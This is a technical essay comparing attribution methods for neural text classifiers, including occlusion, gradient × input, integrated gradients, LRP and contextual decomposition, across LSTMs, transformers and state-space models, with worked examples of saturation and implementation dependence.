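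Occlusion takes the same number of steps to score the words for five classes as for one, because every forward pass produces all the logits. A derivative needs a separate backward pass for each class, so scoring five classes instead of one raises gradient × input from 200 steps to 600 and integrated gradients from 10,000 to 30,000.

Batching can make both methods faster without reducing the total computation. An LSTM has to read words in order, but a graphics processor can run many copies of a sentence in parallel, so all 100 occluded versions can be processed in 100 consecutive steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that the points on an integration path can also share a batch. They take 200 consecutive steps, forwards and back. If the processor has enough capacity, either method is then about as fast as a single derivative. Integrated gradients need more memory, because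 the backward pass uses the stored states of all 50 copies at every word. A million reviews would fill the processor with any of these methods, so 10,000 steps per review would take about 50 times as long as 200.

### Rules to write and rules to choose

Standard deep learning software computes derivatives automatically, and integrated gradients only add a loop. Occlusion needs only the network's outputs, so it works even on a classifier whose weights are private. LRP needs a rule for every type of layer. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues objected that such methods took significant developer effort, because the standard libraries lacked the necessary operations and the programmer had to understand the network's architecture. Programmers can now avoid most of the coding by replacing the slopes and freezing the gates in an ordinary backward pass, but they still have to choose the rules.

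Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, describe how large that choice can be. One common rule for image classifiers has an adjustable constant $\gamma$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_j a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is a unit's output, $w_{jk}$ is its weight to the next layer, and $w_{jk}^+$ is that weight if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit whose value and relevance are both 2. With $\gamma = 0$, the inputs receive relevance 3 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$, they receive 2.4 and −0.4, and with a very large $\gamma$ they receive about 2 and 0. All three pairs add up to 2, so the user can't tell from the sum which is right, and has to set $\gamma$ separately for each layer.

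Text classifiers usually need fewer such decisions. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that the rule with a small $\epsilon$ works well for text, while image networks do well with different rules at different layers. But Arras and colleagues had to try seven values of $\epsilon$ for the proportional gate rule on film reviews, and settled on 0.2, the lowest that was numerically stable. They used 0.001 for the other gate rules.

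Pahde and colleagues propose searching for the best settings automatically. But the search needs a measure of quality, and they acknowledge that researchers don't agree on one and that existing measures partly contradict each other. Occlusion and integrated gradients also require the user to judge what should stand for a missing word, but only once for the whole network.

### One function, two sets of scores

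The function a network computes doesn't determine which LRP rule to use. A sigmoid is a tanh with a different scale and a constant added:

$$\sigma(2z) = \frac{1 + \tanh z}{2}$$

Suppose a gate $\sigma(2z)$ multiplies a signal $s$. One word supplies all of $z$ and so opens the gate, while another word supplies the signal. The product can take either of two forms:

$$\sigma(2z)\, s = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(z)\, s$$

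Both forms give the same output for every input. If $z = 1.5$ and $s = 0.8$, that output is 0.762.

In the first form, the rule that assigns all the relevance to the signal gives the second word 0.762 and the first word zero. In the second form, $\tfrac{1}{2}s$ clearly belongs to the second word, but the other term is a product of two tanh units, neither of which is a sigmoid gate. Deep Taylor decomposition no longer gives a reason to favour one unit in advance, because the product is zero wherever either input is zero. A programmer might reasonably divide this term equally between them.

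| Method | Word that opens the gate | Word that supplies the signal |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal, sigmoid form | 0 | 0.762 |
| LRP, equal split, sigmoid form | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| LRP, equal split, tanh form | 0.181 | 0.581 |
| CD, either form | 0 | 0.400 |
| Gradient × input, either form | 0.108 | 0.377 |
| Occlusion, either form | 0.362 | 0.762 |

Even with the equal split throughout, rewriting the gate cuts the first word's score by more than half. This particular change doesn't affect CD, because CD assigns the constant to the bias and divides up only the differences, which are the same in both forms.

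*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires implementation invariance, meaning that networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, and it rejects methods that, like LRP, violate this requirement. The paper argues that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention the implementation. It also notes that training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly warns that, without this requirement, scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

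Derivatives and integrated gradients meet the requirement because a function's derivative is the same however a computer calculates the function. Occlusion also meets it because it uses only inputs and outputs. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) explains that such methods have no access to the implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad as meeting the requirement and LRP and DeepLIFT as failing it.

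*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says this failure occurs because ratios of finite differences don't obey the chain rule. But the formula it gives is for a single chain of values, where the intermediate difference cancels and the rule holds exactly. The problem arises when several inputs meet in one unit, because the way the method divides credit there can depend on how the network arranges the calculation.

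How badly LRP fails depends on the rule and the type of unit. In a ReLU network with a negligible $\epsilon$, LRP equals gradient × input, so it has the same invariance. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies a different rule, which counts only positive contributions, to an image classifier whose output can't depend on certain parts of the image. Adding a layer with two units that cancel each other out didn't change the classifier's function, but it moved nearly all the relevance to those parts. With a rule that counts both signs, the two units' relevance would also have cancelled.

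Defenders of LRP can reply that networks with equal outputs may still need different explanations. Pahde and colleagues write that LRP treats the network as a system of messages between units, so its scores depend on the network's structure by design. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) strengthens this reply by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanism. Hao's two pair-finding networks gave the same answers, but one counted letters and the other simulated an automaton, so explanations of how they reached those answers should differ.

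This is a good defence of explanations that describe a mechanism, but it covers only some of LRP's behaviour. Rewriting a sigmoid as a tanh plus a constant doesn't give the network a new mechanism. The gate has the same value, depends on the same word and multiplies the same signal, so we learn nothing about how the network works from a change in the scores. Someone who wants to know which words the output depends on also has little reason to accept scores that vary with the implementation.

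Pahde and colleagues suggest *canonization*, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before applying the rules. In image classifiers, for example, they merge the rescaling layers into the neighbouring weighted sums, which leaves the network's function unchanged. This generally improved the explanations, but the size of the improvement depended on how quality was measured. For an LSTM, the standard form could require every gate to be a sigmoid. All users would then get the same scores, but this wouldn't be evidence that a gate deserves no credit.

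### Words that act only through a gate

Giving gates no relevance made LRP far more accurate in the arithmetic and deletion tests, but it also leaves some influential words with a score of zero. In the earlier example, "but" clears a string of complaints from the cell, leaving −0.002. If "superb" then adds 1 and the forget gate stays open, the cell ends at 0.998. LRP assigns 1 to "superb", −0.002 to the complaints and 0 to "but". Without "but", the cell would have ended at 0.143, so occlusion gives "but" the difference, 0.855.

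Gradient × input misses the word "but" only because the gate is saturated. If the gate were half open, the derivative could detect the word, but LRP would still give it zero. Checking the sum of LRP's scores doesn't reveal the omission, since they add up to exactly 0.998. CD also gives "but" zero when scoring it alone, though the user can find its effect by scoring it together with the complaints and comparing the result with their separate scores.

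Arras and colleagues report that this rule gives sensible scores to phrases like "not good", where it might be expected to fail because gates seem well suited to handling negation. They computed LRP scores for 213 two-word phrases that their sentiment classifier labelled negative, using "negative" as the class to explain. On average, the negation scored 2.5, counting toward the class, and the positive word scored −1.4, counting against it, as a reader would expect.

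"Not" and "good" stand for a negation and a positive word. The researchers took eight negations that the classifier labelled neutral on their own and paired each with 50 strongly positive words. The classifier labelled 60% of these phrases negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive. The researchers then kept only the five negations that made a phrase negative at least 40% of the time ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor") and averaged over the phrases labelled negative.

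The averages show that negations in this LSTM don't act only through gates. LRP can assign relevance to a word only through the candidates and the cell, so negations must either add their own evidence to the cell or change what the network adds at the other word. Arras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in full sentences in 2017. When they explained the class "very negative", "n't" counted in favour of the class before "worth" but against it before "waste".

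But the averages don't show that LRP captures the whole effect of a negation. A gate that only blocked "good" would probably leave the classifier close to neutral, and the researchers excluded neutral phrases. That left the phrases in which the negation was most likely to supply negative evidence itself. Occlusion scores could show how much of the effect LRP misses, but the researchers don't report them for these phrases.

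Scores for phrases like "very good" are similarly hard to interpret. Over 347 phrases that the classifier labelled very positive, the average score was 1.1 for the intensifier and 4.5 for the positive word. If "very" works partly by opening the input gate wider for "good", LRP counts the extra amount as part of the score for "good". We can't tell from these averages how much of the 4.5 is due to "very".

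A low score for a negation therefore needs a second check. The classifier wrongly labelled "it never fails to engage us" very negative, and Arras and colleagues concluded from the LRP scores that it had not taken "never" into account. A low score could also mean that "never" acted through a gate. Here, the researchers' other examples support their conclusion, because the classifier still chose very negative for "fails to engage us", without "it never".

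### Matching the measure to the question

The costs in this table are for one class and a sentence of 100 words.

| Question | Measure | LSTM steps |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the output to a small change in each word's vector? | Derivative saliency | 200 |
| What would the output be without one particular word? | Occlusion of that word | 200 |
| How much does each word matter, with the others in place? | Occlusion of every word | 10,000 |
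| How does the change from a baseline divide among the words, regardless of implementation? | Integrated gradients, 50 points | 10,000 |
| Which words supplied the signals behind the output? | LRP | 200 |
| What does combining two words add? | CD for each word and for the pair | 300 |

Occlusion requires a lot of computation only when scoring every word. A developer who suspects that a director's name decided how the model classified a review can test this with one extra pass, which takes the same amount of computation as a derivative. Occluding a group of redundant words together also takes one pass.

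For a large collection of texts, a reasonable compromise is to run LRP on every text and then occlude a few words in each. With ten occlusions, a 100-word review takes 1,200 steps in total, about an eighth as many as occluding every word. The ten words should include negations and conjunctions such as "but", even where LRP scores them near zero, because choosing the words with the highest LRP scores would leave out any word that acts only through a gate.

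## Whether the argument holds for attention and state-space models

Both failures of the derivative come from an LSTM's squashing functions and its step-by-step reading. Most current language models are *transformers*, which don't read this way. A transformer keeps one vector per word and updates all of them together in a stack of layers. Words exchange information through *attention*. Each word's vector produces a query, a key and a value, and the word doing the reading receives a weighted average of values:

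$$z_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $q$ is the reading word's query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of word $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into weights $a_i$ that add up to 1.

An LSTM carries information about the first word through one update per later word, but a transformer can pass it directly to the last word's position through attention. In the transformer BERT, which has 12 layers, information passes through at most 12 rounds of attention, whether the text has 20 words or 200. The derivative therefore needn't shrink with distance, so the main reason to expect decay over time in an LSTM doesn't apply to a transformer.

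Depth causes a different problem. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) blame the poor results of gradient × input in transformers on derivatives that become noisy as they pass through many layers. This noise can disturb any word's score, whether the word comes early or late in the text.

### Saturated attention

The attention softmax can still saturate. As in the final softmax, the derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is only 0.0099 when $a = 0.99$.

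Suppose the last word of a review attends to two words, "superb", with a value of 1, and "dreadful", with a value of −1. The last word's query matches the key of "superb", while "dreadful" has a score of 0. Setting the query to zero makes the two attention weights equal, so the output becomes zero.

| Score of "superb" | Weight on "superb" | Output | Gradient × input, value of "superb" | Gradient × input, query | Change when the query is set to zero |
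|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.731 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.091 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

The derivative through the key of "superb" is as small as the one through the query. But "superb" also contributes its value, and the slope of that path is the attention weight, which is largest when attention saturates. A fully attended word therefore keeps its score. The last word doesn't benefit from this path if all it does is direct attention to "superb", so gradient × input misses it for the same reason that it missed a "but" acting through an LSTM's forget gate.

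The output's derivative with respect to an attention score can also vanish without saturation. It equals $a_i(v_i - o)$, so if "superb" and "excellent" both have a value of 1 and share the attention equally, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Lowering one word's score moves weight to the other, which leaves the output at 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this redistribution attention self-repair, and counters it partly by adjusting the softmax's temperature when calculating derivatives.

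### Approximating the effect of a component

Evidence that trained transformers saturate comes from researchers who score a model's internal components instead of its words. In *activation patching*, they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's value with its value on a second prompt, and measure the change in output. This resembles occlusion, except that the replacement is a value from a real prompt instead of zero. Each component requires a separate pass, and in *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

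*Attribution patching*, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with value $n$ on the first prompt and $n'$ on the second, the estimate is

$$(n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

where $L$ measures the output. This is gradient × input with a change in the component in place of the input, so it can miss a component that sits on a flat part of a curve. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found many influential queries and keys that the estimate had ranked far too low. For many of them, patching changed the attention weights substantially, as one would expect if saturation had caused the error.

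Their remedy recalculates the softmax with the new query or key and uses derivatives only from the attention weights onwards. In the example with a score of 10, setting the query to zero changes the weights from about 1 and 0 to 0.5 each. The estimate is then −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1, which is correct. The method replaces the softmax's tangent with a secant, much as LRP and DeepLIFT do for a tanh. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

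Kramár and colleagues also found a cause of false negatives unrelated to saturated attention. A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers, and a small error in estimating either then hides the total. To disrupt the cancellation, they block the derivative at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

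Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that local fixes leave most of the error in place, because it arises in the network after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's curvature alone produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang count Kramár and colleagues' method among the local fixes, but this result doesn't test that method, which recalculates the softmax instead of relying on its curvature at one point.

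Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term for the whole network, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = n' - n$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. Saturation weakens this correction too, since a flat curve also has a small second derivative. In the example with a score of 10, the term raises the estimated effect of removing the query from 0.0009 to only 0.005, while the true effect is 1. Their warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by that of the first-order estimate, still works. It is 5 here, and a value near 1 is already a reason to distrust the estimate.

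Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.90, because the later steps leave the flat region. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang's five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models of that size.

### LRP meets the gate problem again

Multiplying attention weights by values confronts LRP with the same choice as an LSTM's gates. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the weights as constants and gives the values all the relevance. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives half to the weights and half to the values. It then passes the weights' half back to the scores:

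$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

This rule uses the softmax's derivative at the real input, the kind of tangent that LRP avoids for a tanh. Achtibat and colleagues chose it to avoid dividing by zero. The softmax gives positive weights even when every score is zero, so a rule that passes all the relevance back can assign some to a zero score, and the next step then divides by that zero. With two such rules, relevances that otherwise stayed between −4 and 4 grew to around $10^{15}$.

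Using the tangent makes saturation a problem again. With a score of 10, AttnLRP assigns a relevance of 0.5 to the value of "superb" and 0.0002 to the query, and nearly half the output goes to a bias term that belongs to no word. CP-LRP assigns 1 to "superb" and 0 to the query. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that relevance stops at a saturated softmax, but reply that it still passes through the value path. Their reply answers the objection for "superb" but not for the word that supplied the query.

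The result of AttnLRP's equal split also depends on how the programmer groups a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. In two networks that computed the same function but grouped the multiplications in attention differently, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while the scores from integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

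Transformers have another flat direction that the standard LSTM lacks. Their normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its root mean square of 3.54 gives (0.85, 1.13). For the first number in the output, gradient × input assigns 0.54 to the 3 and −0.54 to the 4, which add up to zero instead of 0.85. LRP holds the divisor constant and assigns the whole 0.85 to the 3. Its scores therefore have the right sum, but they miss the effect of the 4, whose removal would raise that number to 1.41.

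In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the derivatives in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people swap roles and the model predicts who receives an object. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with activation patching. The feed-forward blocks are the parts of each layer that process each word separately.

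| Model | Derivative, feed-forward | LRP, feed-forward | Derivative, attention | LRP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

Across eight models and three kinds of component, LRP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. But the researchers used no special rule for attention, so the softmax kept its ordinary derivative. The improvement must come from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, multiplicative gates. This supports replacing derivatives in those places, but it is little evidence about saturated attention. Even LRP's correlations were moderate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model.

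### Recurrence without a tanh between steps

Gated recurrence has returned in *selective state-space models*, of which Mamba is a prominent example. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, write the recurrence as

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where the model computes $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input. Applying the first equation repeatedly gives

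$$y_T = C_T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\bar A_T \cdots \bar A_{t+1}\big)\, \bar B_t x_t$$

The product of $\bar A$ matrices acts like the LSTM's forget gates, so a derivative that fades along this path again reflects real forgetting. A single state-space layer can't keep a word while losing its derivative, the way the simple recurrent network with a weight of 2 did with "superb", because no squashing function acts between one state and the next.

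The calculation of $\bar A_t$ can still saturate. In Mamba, each of its entries is $e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}$, where $\lambda$ is a learned decay rate and $\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{z_t})$ is a step size that depends on the input. With $\lambda = 1$, the entry equals $1/(1+e^{z_t})$, which is a sigmoid gate. If the word "but" clears the state by pushing this gate to 0.0025, the gate has the same near-zero slope as in an LSTM.

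Gradient × input has further problems in Mamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues identified three places where its scores stop adding up to the output, and changed the backward pass at each:

- The activation function SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$, gives −0.24 at an input of −2, but gradient × input gives +0.18. MambaLRP holds the sigmoid constant, which restores −0.24.
- The matrices $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, which adds extra terms to the derivative. MambaLRP holds all three constant.
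- Each block multiplies its output by a gate, and gradient × input counts this product twice. MambaLRP holds half of the product constant.

In the Mamba tests, holding half the product constant worked better than giving one factor all the relevance, whereas splitting relevance between gate and signal had failed badly in the 2019 LSTM tests. The results probably differ because Mamba's gate is a SiLU, which outputs zero when its input is zero, so the ratio of its output to its input can't grow without limit as a sigmoid's can.

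On Mamba-130M, gradient × input scores often summed to a value far from the output, while MambaLRP's sums came close. But MambaLRP treats $\bar A_t$ as a constant, so the word "but" gets a score of zero if it affects the output only through $\bar A_t$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that MambaLRP far outperformed the derivative methods in their benchmarks. However, in one negative film review they show, every method, including gradient × input, gave "disgusting" a positive score.

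*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes an attempt to make LRP easier to adapt to new architectures. The method attaches rules to the individual operations that automatic differentiation records, so that the program can apply LRP to any network built from those operations.

The *xLSTM*, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, changes the gates themselves. In its version with a scalar memory, the input gate is an exponential, which doesn't flatten as it grows. But the network also divides the cell by a running total of the gates, so what it reads from the cell is a weighted average of the candidates:

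$$\sum_t a_t\, g_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{i_t\, f_{t+1}\cdots f_T}{\sum_k i_k\, f_{k+1}\cdots f_T}$$

With exponential input gates, the weight $a_t$ is a softmax with forgetting added, and its slope is again $a_t(1-a_t)$. The candidates still pass through a tanh, so a word with nearly all the weight can also lose its derivative there, unlike a word in a transformer, whose value doesn't pass through a tanh. These predictions come from the equations and need testing on trained networks. Contextual decomposition would need new rules before it could be applied here, since Arras and colleagues noted in 2019 that it had no clear form for other recurrent architectures.

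### Whether the LSTM ranking holds

On LSTMs, gradient × input usually did worse than LRP, and integrated gradients fell between the two or close to one of them. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar order on three larger transformers. For LLaMA 2-7b, they replaced tokens with zeros in two runs, one starting with the highest-scoring tokens and the other with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. For the other two models, they recorded how often the top-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question.

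| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, answers | Flan-T5-XL, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Gradient × input was barely better than random on LLaMA 2. AttnLRP did best on every task. Integrated gradients were much less dependable and scored close to random on Flan-T5-XL, though they were computed with only 20 steps, which may have been too few. SmoothGrad had done well on a large LSTM but failed on most of these tasks.

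The best LRP rule for products also changed. CP-LRP, the counterpart of the rule that worked on LSTMs, did worse than AttnLRP here. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports the opposite for BERT when methods are judged by how well their scores correlate with the effect of masking one token at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two LRP versions were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. Bypassing the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

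Single deletions are a questionable standard for long texts. When the same researchers removed many tokens in order of score, the single-deletion scores separated important from unimportant tokens less well on the longer reviews (3.14) than AttnLRP (6.36) or CP-LRP (6.75) did. Redundant words could explain this, as they did in LSTMs.

Transformers also compensate for missing components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that, across models and throughout their training text, later parts of a model often make up for some of an attention head's direct effect when researchers remove it. Activation patching, which researchers use as the standard for judging the approximations, can therefore understate a component's contribution to the original output.
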